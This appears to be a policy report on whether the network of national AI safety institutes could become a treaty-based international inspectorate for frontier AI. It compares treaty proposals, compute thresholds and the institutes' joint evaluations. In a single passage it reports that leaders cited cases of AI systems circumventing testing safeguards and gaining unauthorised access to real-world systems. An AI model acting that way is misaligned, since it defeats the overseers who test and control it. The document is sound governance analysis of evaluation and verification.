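# National AI safety institutes as the nucleus of a treaty-based international testing body

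## The network of government AI evaluators and the idea of a treaty body

An AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced AI models and researches how to test them. It works mainly on frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Its main tool is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do and especially whether it could help someone cause serious harm. An institute might measure how much a model can help an untrained user break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Official names vary and include Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nine countries and the European Union have joined their offices in a voluntary group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network).

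No treaty yet limits how states or companies may build frontier models. If governments negotiate one, somebody will have to check that the parties comply, and the institutes' staff already examine frontier models. The idea is therefore to make the Network the technical arm of a future treaty, with a task like that of the inspectors who check nuclear material for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). At present the Network has little in common with the IAEA except technical expertise, and its experts work for its members rather than for the Network itself.

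### Origin, members and names

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union released the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. The Network grew out of that statement and held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Shortly before the meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, noted that the participants were almost the same as the Seoul signatories. Kenya had joined, and Germany and Italy now took part only through the EU. The ten members were the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Kenya, Japan, Singapore, the Republic of Korea and Australia. Membership had not changed by July 2026, when AISI published *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

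The group was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, it took its present name in early December 2025 at a meeting CAISI hosted in San Diego. The UK government announced the new name and the UK's new role as Network Coordinator on 9 December 2025, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It described the coordinator as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement, but did not mention a secretariat, a budget or any authority over the other members.

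The new name dropped the word "safety", and the UK government spoke of a "re-focus" on the science of measurement. This need not take the Network further from treaty work, because states that had to rely on one another's test results would first need to agree on how to test, and the members have begun to do that. Shortly before meeting in Seoul in July 2026, they completed their first best-practice document, for third-party evaluators (outside organisations that test models). According to AISI's summary, the guidance covers how to define an evaluation's purpose and choose benchmarks to match, how to keep results comparable, and how to keep logs and find errors. It also covers capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that a low score reflects the model and not a badly designed test. Further guidance is to follow, particularly on AI agents. The institutes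 have also run joint tests.

Adan and colleagues advised the Network not to address how much risk is acceptable, because the answer depends more on values than on evidence. A treaty would have to settle that question, in its text or through a political organ, before any tester could report that a party had exceeded the limit.

### A forum without powers

The founding document is short. In its mission statement of 21 November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world" and its members as "technical organisations". The members named four areas of work:

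- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems, with the most relevant results shared among them
- common best practices for testing, which "may include" joint exercises and the exchange of results from domestic evaluations
- shared approaches to matters such as how to interpret a test
- inclusion, meaning that countries at every level of development should get information and technical tools

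Each of these begins with "we plan to" and includes the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The members undertook all of it "in line with our mandates", so each office stays within what its government allows.

The Network lacks several things that a treaty organisation needs. The leaders of institutes and offices launched it with a statement that is not a treaty and creates no obligation that one state could hold another to. The statement does not give the Network legal personality, which is the capacity to sign agreements, employ staff or hold property in its own name. It also provides for no inspectors and gives nobody the power to demand a model, a document or entry to a building. Some members may have such powers under their own law, but they did not pass them to the Network.

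Adan and colleagues described the Network in much the same way just before its launch. It had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and they thought it was more a gathering of entities than an entity itself. They wanted more structure. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes, countries just beginning work on AI safety would be associates, and companies, universities and others could be observers. A secretariat would have some permanent seats, probably for the UK and the US, and some rotating ones. They also raised the absence of China, which has promoted its own AI organisation. They suggested that Chinese researchers or university centres could join as associates or observers, since the United States and its allies might be reluctant to admit the Chinese government.

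Votes and a secretariat would make the Network more like an organisation, but it would still depend on goodwill for its information. Adan and colleagues saw two difficulties even with members sharing test results among themselves. AI companies let institutes test their models under voluntary agreements, and might be less willing to allow testing if the institutes passed the results on. Some results, such as how well a model can assist a cyberattack, also bear on national security, and a government may not want to show those to all the other members. Both difficulties would be greater in a treaty body that included rivals.

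### What a treaty body would add

Verification means gathering and analysing evidence on whether a party is keeping to an agreement. Suppose a treaty obliged each state to make sure that no company released a frontier model before testers had checked whether it could help to make biological weapons. A capability evaluation would show what one model could do. Verification would also have to establish that the company released the same model that was tested, and that the state had not left other models out of its declaration. An institute with excellent tests could fail at both tasks, because neither involves measuring how a model performs.

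Compliance assessment means using the evidence from verification to judge whether a party has kept its obligations. The evidence may be technical, but the judgement has legal and political consequences, and a treaty can assign it to people other than those who carry out the verification. An inspectorate is the staff of an international body who carry out verification, including on-site inspections.

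The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is the usual model for such a body. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its parties without nuclear weapons to accept these checks. Each of them concludes a safeguards agreement, a treaty that gives the IAEA the right to check the state's nuclear material. Inspectors examine records, measure material, and install seals and cameras. They are international civil servants who may not take instructions from any government. If the evidence suggests a breach, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides whether the state has failed to comply and can report it to the UN Security Council.

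### The declarations of autumn 2026

A group of national leaders asked for something closer to this model in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. The leaders cited recent cases in which AI systems had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They called on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and on governments to coordinate standards and report serious incidents to one another. They also asked UN member states to start from existing mechanisms and to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

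The word "explore" in the Call does not commit the signatories to a result. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the new body would "verify compliance", which is more than the signatories wrote. An institution that enables verification might send its own inspectors, or it might only set methods and leave the checking to national institutes. The Network could have a place in either arrangement, but the Call does not name it.

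The Finnish presidency listed leaders or ministers from twenty countries as signatories: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The President of the European Commission also signed. The Call stayed open for endorsement, so the list may have grown; Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed.

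Seven weeks later, on 9 November, nine states and nine companies signed a second text in Paris. The Élysée issued it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The full text and list of signatories are in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States and China again did not sign.

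This time the signatories named the Network. They recognised the role it can play "in making evaluation methods and results more comparable and accessible to countries" in different regions, and they agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They gave it no part in checking compliance. They mentioned verification once, in a list of matters that need quick results, and assigned it to no one. The compliance they discussed was that of AI developers with standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, overseen by those authorities and with independent outside evaluation. A treaty inspectorate would instead check whether the states themselves, including the authorities that supervise the companies, were keeping their promises.

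The Paris signatories credited the September Call with helping to lay the groundwork, but they left out its proposal for an international institution. The closest provision in their text is an offer to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incident reports would help. The developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, and support for independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thought the result lacked enforcement power. That is a fair description of its legal force, since the text has no procedure for dealing with a signatory who ignores it.

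Set against the lists as first published, the Network's members divide as follows.

| Network member | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Signed | – |
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| European Union | Signed (Commission) | – |
| France | – | Signed |
| Japan | – | Signed |
| Kenya | Signed | – |
| Republic of Korea | – | – |
| Singapore | Signed | – |
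| United Kingdom | – | Signed |
| United States | – | – |

Only half of the members, then, had backed even exploring an institution for verification, and the Network's own coordinator was not among them.

The UK has put its effort into the G20, which it will chair in 2027 and which includes both the United States and China. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that AI would be at the centre of the British presidency, which would aim to agree common global principles and standards, as the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office named the plan the "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham proposed four guardrails: humans should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about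 risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks; and the public should have reason to be confident that AI serves good ends. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

That would make a national institute the drafter of international standards and a source of technical help abroad, which goes some way towards the role a treaty body's laboratory might play. But the Prime Minister's Office mentioned neither a treaty nor an international body to verify one, and it requested transparency from companies rather than requiring it. Domestic law will not fill the gap soon. The government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain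 prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A British agreement with Norway is looser still. On 12 November the two countries said in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that their institutes would share good practice in testing, but that the statement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

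*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argued that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the support of the United States and China. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), an article on the Greek news site Enikos summarising a Politico report, described American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Governments may still be able to agree on principles, but accepting an inspectorate would be harder, since they would have to let foreigners examine some of their most valuable and secret technology.

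Any plan to build such an inspectorate out of the Network has to specify which legal instrument could turn a forum of national offices into a body with rights against states, and whether any of the work could begin before a treaty is in force. It also has to establish how independent the staff would need to be, since every institute answers to a government or to the European Commission, and the most capable models come from companies in a few countries. The plan must also set out what inspectors would need the power to see and demand from developers, who now largely decide for themselves what to show outside testers.

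## Published proposals for an international AI verification agency

The idea of an international inspectorate for AI predates most of the institutes. In spring 2023 OpenAI's cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence" (Klein and Patrick 2024, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*). Academics, companies and the UN Secretary-General took up the comparison within months. But according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, nobody offered a substantive plan at the time. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) found 49 proposals for new bodies and sorted them into seven models. Only one model was for enforcing standards or restrictions. The others covered work such as building scientific consensus, joint research and sharing benefits.

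More complete designs have appeared since then, and they differ in how much work they leave to the national institutes. In one, the institutes set the rules and judge the models. In others, a new agency coordinates the institutes. The strictest designs give the testing to a new organisation with its own staff.

### Giving the institutes the decisions

Of the published proposals, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would rely most on the institutes. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group, first proposed it in a 2024 article for *Time*. In *New AI safety treaty paper out* (2025), the group described it as a plan to pause AI when the institutes determine that its risks have become unacceptable. Development may continue until then, which is why the treaty is called "conditional".

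*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) turns the idea into a list of provisions for a treaty between states. The treaty would ideally cover models that companies or governments build, for civilian or military use. Its first provision is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and it requires large numbers of chips that outsiders can count, so a threshold works as a first filter for models that may be dangerous.

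Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes choose the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it, revise it, and add other measures if they wished. This would give the institutes considerable power, because the thresholds in earlier treaty proposals listed in the paper range widely, from 10²¹ FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil) through 10²³ (Tolga Bilge) and 10²⁴ (Robert Trager and colleagues) to 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI). By Belfield's figures, the lowest threshold would have covered OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, which took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and is not considered dangerous today, while the highest would only just have covered GPT-4 of 2023, which took about 2 × 10²⁵.

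The institutes or other public testers would examine each model above the threshold during training, at intervals the institutes approve. They would have more than black-box access, which only lets a tester enter questions and read the answers, as an ordinary user does. White-box access lets a tester inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and internal activity, and train the model further to see what it could learn to do. Grey-box access allows some of this. Accredited private firms could separately audit the developer's security and management.

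The institutes would then have to satisfy themselves that the model poses no unacceptable risk, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. They could require the developer to provide a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below set limits. If the institutes found a risk unacceptable, the states party to the treaty would have to make sure that development pauses.

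In their abstract, Scholefield and colleagues describe a network of institutes "with authority to pause development", but their recommendations make the states responsible for enforcing a pause. A finding by the institutes would therefore oblige a government to act against the company under its own law, and the plan only works if each party has passed such a law. Somebody would also have to track chips and visit data centres to catch undeclared models. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might do the inspections, because this could reduce suspicion between states, but they do not say how it would relate to the institutes.

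The proposals treat the United States and China as necessary parties. China is not a member of the Network, so either it would have to join or the treaty would have to recognise Chinese testers separately.

### An agency to coordinate the institutes

The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in September 2024, had already proposed a looser arrangement. It came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a powerful model is safe. An international body would bring those authorities together and ensure that every state adopts a minimum set of measures, including a register of models and "tripwires", or danger signs agreed in advance. Over time, the body could set standards and use verification to enforce them. States would recognise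 one another's safety frameworks, and a state that fell short could lose access to the others' markets.

Belfield's International AI Agency has a similar division of labour, with much more detail on how to get there. Each country would first write its own rules for frontier models, starting at about 10²⁶ FLOP and raising the figure over time so that it only ever covers a few systems. The agency would harmonise those national rules and monitor whether states and companies follow them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology and help to share its benefits. Belfield lays out five phases:

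1. The institutes evaluate a generation of frontier models.
2. They develop the Network, with secure ways to share data and a common approach to testing.
3. Governments agree on safeguards at the international AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor compliance, at first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised and with what the institutes found.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of the largest data centres.

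The second phase contains Belfield's most useful idea for the Network. If the institutes agree on the best procedure for testing for some danger, and each country writes that procedure into its own regulations, they have created an international standard without negotiating a treaty. The members' best-practice document is a start on agreeing on procedures, but nothing obliges members to write them into regulation.

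Belfield relies on access to chips as the incentive for the later phases. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement, set up alongside the agency, would export the most advanced AI chips in large quantities only to states that meet the agency's standards. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, nearly all in the United States or allied countries. An adverse finding could therefore cut off a state's supply, which is a serious penalty for an agency that cannot coerce states itself. Belfield admits that the arrangement would encourage smuggling and that states without access might resent it as an unfair division between haves and have-nots.

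He also thinks China would probably stay outside. Relations with the United States are poor, China objects to the existing chip controls, and the Americans and their allies worry about espionage. An agency of American allies could still make testing more consistent among its members, but it would do little to assure the United States and China about each other's models.

Belfield answers several objections to the comparison with the IAEA. Some critics point out that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree in the same way about AI. He replies that the institutes' evaluations will supply the missing evidence. This only partly answers the objection, since governments would still have to agree on how much risk to accept. Other critics object that AI is intangible software. Belfield grants this for the finished model but replies that training one takes expensive chips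 and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can observe. He openly assumes that progress will keep coming from ever larger training runs. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with modest computing power, inspectors would have much less to observe.

The most direct proposal for the Network came in July 2026 from two former members of the UN's advisory body on AI. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) responds to an article in which Sam Altman called for a forum led by the United States. Chesterman and Hall want an independent, globally representative International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which they say could give the Network's work on measurement "a global home". The agency would support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build up their regulators, and provide a place to share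 information about frontier risks, but it would not license every model.

Chesterman and Hall argue that a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies could begin without waiting for a universal treaty, led by middle powers such as the United Kingdom, France, India, Japan and Singapore. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but would not delay the start for either.

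Chesterman and Hall's design is the easiest to start and the closest to what the Network already does, but it has the least to do with verification. They propose no inspection rights, and a coalition without the United States and China could not require most of the leading developers to open their models. The coalition might build the methods and reputation a later treaty body would need.

### A separate inspectorate

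The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation in California whose leaders argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would lead to human extinction. It wants a body that can stop development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a complete draft treaty with these limits:

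- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer's state must report the training run beforehand, including all the code and data, and the run needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers are free to proceed.
- Further training of an existing model may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are strict enough that a company could not legally train another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To make compliance verifiable, states would move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities.

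The draft also restricts research, because advances in training efficiency make any compute threshold more permissive each year unless it is revised. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that now takes 81 (3⁴) times as much compute, or about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly four times the compute of GPT-4. The draft would slow these efficiency gains by banning research into them, and would let developers of monitored models use only techniques on an approved list.

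A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would do the technical work. Its own officials would run the evaluations, at its own facilities or in monitored data centres, and use the results to judge whether the thresholds need to change. They could order a pause if a model in training showed worrying capabilities. The national institutes would have no part in this testing, but they could be useful beforehand, since Scher and colleagues ask governments to fund evaluation research and recruit specialists now.

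Political control would lie with an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The Council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats the further condition that American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve every monitored training run. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They describe a gradual route towards it, starting with a joint declaration by the two governments, followed by confidential exchanges about their most important systems and advance notice of large training runs.

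*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits as MIRI's proposal but gives the decisions to a much broader group than MIRI's council. All parties would meet in a conference with one vote each. A council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, would approve inspections by simple majority, and no member would have a veto. The agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, whereas Scher and colleagues would have the technical body share it with the American and Chinese governments.

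*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University, draws on the history of arms control to argue that a multilateral AI treaty needs a "purpose-built inspectorate" modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The paper uses a database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the two sides inspected each other in 95% of cases. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate. The data support a milder conclusion, because more than half of the multilateral cases did not use an institution's inspectors, and some treaties delegated the job to an existing organisation.

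The Uppsala design would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, with site visits when something looks wrong. Its most original feature is that unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically. Under existing treaties, a state usually has to accuse another state first, and in practice no state does so when the suspect has a powerful ally.

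| Proposal | Legal basis | National institutes | Who decides | Main powers | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues: Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Treaty | Set the threshold, test models, judge the risk | The institutes, with no voting rule | States must pause a model if the institutes find it too risky | Both needed |
| IDAIS: body of safety authorities | Agreements between states | Domestic authorities assess developers' safety cases | Domestic authorities, within common minimum rules | Standards, later verification, loss of market access | Not specified |
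| Belfield: International AI Agency | National laws, then an agency and a chip agreement | Evaluate models and develop common standards | Agency on compliance, members on chip exports | Monitoring, later inspections, loss of chip supply | US-led, China probably outside |
| Chesterman and Hall: International Artificial Intelligence Agency | Coalition first | Contribute methods of measurement | Open | Standards, evidence and advice | Neither needed at the start |
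| Scher and colleagues: MIRI draft agreement | Treaty | No part in testing | US–China council by consensus | Approving and pausing training runs, inspections, sanctions | Both needed |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: annotated treaty | Treaty | Agency has its own technical staff | Council of 15, mostly by majority | Same training limits, inspections | Both have reserved seats |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues: purpose-built inspectorate | Multilateral treaty | Not discussed | Open, with automatic triggers for inspection | Continuous monitoring, site visits | Question set aside |

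### The same offices as legislator, tester and judge

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, one network of AI safety institutes would write the rule, test models against it and decide whether they comply. Some national regulators also combine these roles. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets numerical safety goals for reactors and inspects the plants, but Congress can change its powers and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The treaty proposal does not include a council of states to oversee the institutes, a way for developers to appeal, or a procedure for resolving disagreements between institutes.

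Suppose the British institute concludes that a Californian company's model could help someone make a pathogen, while the American institute thinks the company's safeguards are good enough. If any single institute can trigger a pause, a British or Chinese office could halt an American company. The United States would hardly accept that. If only the home institute's finding counts, each government judges its own companies and the others have to trust its judgment, which is the problem verification is supposed to solve. A vote among the institutes would avoid both results, but the Network would need voting rights and a legal authority that it does not have.

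In practice, much of the judgement might fall to the home institute anyway. Scholefield and colleagues draw on work by Marta Ziosi and others, who expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. Other states would then have to accept results they could not reproduce, from an institute whose government had the most to gain from the model's success.

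*AI needs trust* (2026), an article from the Lowy Institute think tank, argues that Australia should specialise in verification because it has no frontier AI companies and so avoids a conflict of interest. A verifier whose country hosts such companies might go easy on them or use an inspection to learn a rival's methods. However, China would not regard Australia as neutral because of its alliance with the United States. The article does not present Australia's AI Safety Institute as ready for the task, as it is an advisory body with 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years and no mandate for verification. It proposes a research programme that the institute would plan with the office responsible for Australia's nuclear and chemical safeguards.

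The Lowy criterion would exclude the most experienced members if it were applied to the whole Network. The American and British institutes, which jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, both belong to countries with leading developers. It might help to pair specialists from an experienced institute with testers from countries that have no company to protect. The developer would then have to open its model to several governments instead of one.

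Another problem is the evidence behind a finding. Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice build a weapon. Many results will therefore be inconclusive, and the outcome will depend on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues put it on the developer, because the institutes have to be satisfied that the risk is acceptable. A cautious institute could stop almost any frontier model on that basis, which is the kind of decision that Adan and colleagues advised the Network to avoid.

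MIRI's draft puts politicians above the testers, but its Council needs consensus to act, so it could not find that China or the United States had violated the agreement without that country's consent. As a last resort, Scher and colleagues would let any party with credible evidence take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, which the Council would review afterwards. The final means of enforcement between the two great powers would therefore lie outside the organisation. Majority voting in the book's treaty removes the veto, but both countries would have to accept that other states could outvote them on the inspection of their own data centres.

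States could keep the institutes and still divide the work. They could set the threshold with the institutes' advice, testers with no stake in the company could examine the model, and a council of states could decide whether a breach had occurred, as the IAEA's Board of Governors does. The council might be slow or deadlocked, but a government would have more reason to accept a finding from a body on which it has a seat than one from another government's technical office.

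### Pay and speed

Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise two practical objections to copying existing inspectorates, the first of which is pay. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while a senior machine learning engineer at a frontier company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The bottom of the engineers' range is nearly four times the top of the inspectors'. Nuclear and chemical inspectors come from fields with few private employers to compete for them, whereas AI companies would want to hire almost anyone qualified to inspect them. The OPCW also limits most of its staff to seven years and already loses expertise as a result.

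The Uppsala team treat this shortage as a problem for the new inspectorate to solve, but it is also an argument for using the institutes. A new organisation would have to recruit from the same small pool as the companies and the national testers, and might weaken the testers as it grew. An agency that commissioned tests from the institutes would start with experienced teams. It would still face the shortage, because the institutes are government offices and their staff can also leave for the companies.

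The second objection is speed. The OPCW's 1997 procedures still largely work because chemical weapons have not changed much, but the Uppsala team estimates that AI capabilities advance in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The Network took about 20 months from its first meeting to complete its first best-practice document, which is most of a cycle even on the slowest estimate. Still, technical offices can revise a document without parliamentary approval, while a treaty amendment may need ratification in every member state.

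This suggests putting the tests and numerical thresholds in annexes or rules that a smaller body can change, rather than in the treaty's main text. Both MIRI-linked drafts do something similar. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could tighten a threshold immediately, and the change would expire after 30 days unless the council extended it. In the version by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could block an extension.

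### Whether the United States and China have to join

The designs with the strongest powers need both the United States and China from the beginning. The Center for American Progress (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that his country could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". By contrast, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that outsiders could verify and audit the limits. If they are right, Bessent's objection is a reason to build a verification body, since without one he has no way of knowing whether China has paused.

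The historical record is less encouraging. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. In 2024, Klein and Patrick expected governments to produce non-binding agreements and declarations in the short term, and the declarations of autumn 2026 fit that forecast.

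Neither China nor the United States has a tester ready for the role that the Conditional AI Safety Treaty describes. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the institutes, it mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear set up to test frontier models. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) still found no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks in Beijing, and several agencies competing for the role in Washington. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, but GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) notes that developers' participation is voluntary.

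Two other proposals try to work around the lack of a common institution. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies without waiting for new technology that makes cheating impossible. The Center for American Progress suggests a smaller first step, a working group in which the two governments would explain how they use testing. Each government would first have to decide which of its agencies to send.

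## The institutes' joint tests and the access they rest on

A treaty body that judged models by their capabilities would need reliable tests and timely access to the models. The Network's members have practised testing together since 2024, mostly on models whose weights anyone could download. In Britain and the United States, access to unreleased models still depends on the developers' consent.

### How a capability evaluation works

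Testers start from a harm, such as an unskilled person using a model to break into a company's network. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes the next step, risk modelling, as working out how a particular ability could lead to that harm. The intruder has to find a weak point, write code that exploits it and move on to other machines, and a test can cover each of these steps.

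The testers then write or choose tasks. For cyber skills they often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target system. A program can score these. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a proxy, such as questions about fixing a failed laboratory procedure. They then need evidence that results on the proxy track the real danger.

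Next they try to bring out the model's best performance. They give it software, known as scaffolding, that lets it run commands, open files and work through a problem in many steps. They vary the instructions and the amount of reasoning, and they may train the model further or bypass the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. The Network's best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to do this tuning on one set of tasks and report results from another. It suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, with a handful set aside for early experiments. Testers who tuned and reported on the same tasks would probably overstate how well the model does on new ones.

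A model may solve a task once and fail it the next time, so testers run each task repeatedly. How they combine the results changes what they measure. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its average score is 10%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The second measure, called pass@10, is the better guide to the danger if an attacker can keep trying. Another AI model often marks open-ended answers, and NAAIMES asks evaluators to check a sample of its marks against human judgements.

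Finally, the testers need something to compare the score with. AISI uses experts, novices or earlier models, depending on the harm. The most direct comparison is a human uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others use existing tools such as internet search. These studies take a long time, so in 2024 the institute described a tiered system that began with automated tests, which took one to two weeks including quality checks. Worrying results would lead to manual testing, and then to several weeks of work by specialists, possibly including an uplift study.

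The Network's guidance covers only automated testing with existing benchmarks. It leaves out agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own), expert testing, uplift studies, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. AISI warned in 2024 against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. The members' common method therefore does not yet cover the tests a treaty body would most want before it accused a party of a breach.

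### Three joint exercises

The members have published three joint exercises. They ran them to learn how to test together, and the models' scores were a secondary interest.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Members taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, performance in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore, with advice from the others |
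| Second, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | All except the US |
| Third, published July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two open models for cyber tasks | Agents handling fraud and sensitive data in nine languages; cyber tasks | All except the US |

The pilot is the most instructive for a treaty, because three institutes gave the same tests to the same model and got different results. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the American team scored Llama at 96.4% on school mathematics and the Singaporean team at 89.9%, although both showed the model the same eight worked examples. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to how the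 software picked out its final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for the reading comprehension test. The American team, which spent more time on its prompt and had the model reason step by step, measured a score of 82.7. Singapore measured 77.5 and the UK 73.3. The American and British teams reported margins of error of 0.3 and 0.4 points, but those margins don't cover the choice of method, and their scores were 9.4 points apart. If a treaty had set a limit of 80, only the American institute would have found the model over it. To find out why their results differed, rival governments would have to be willing to open their code and logs to one another.

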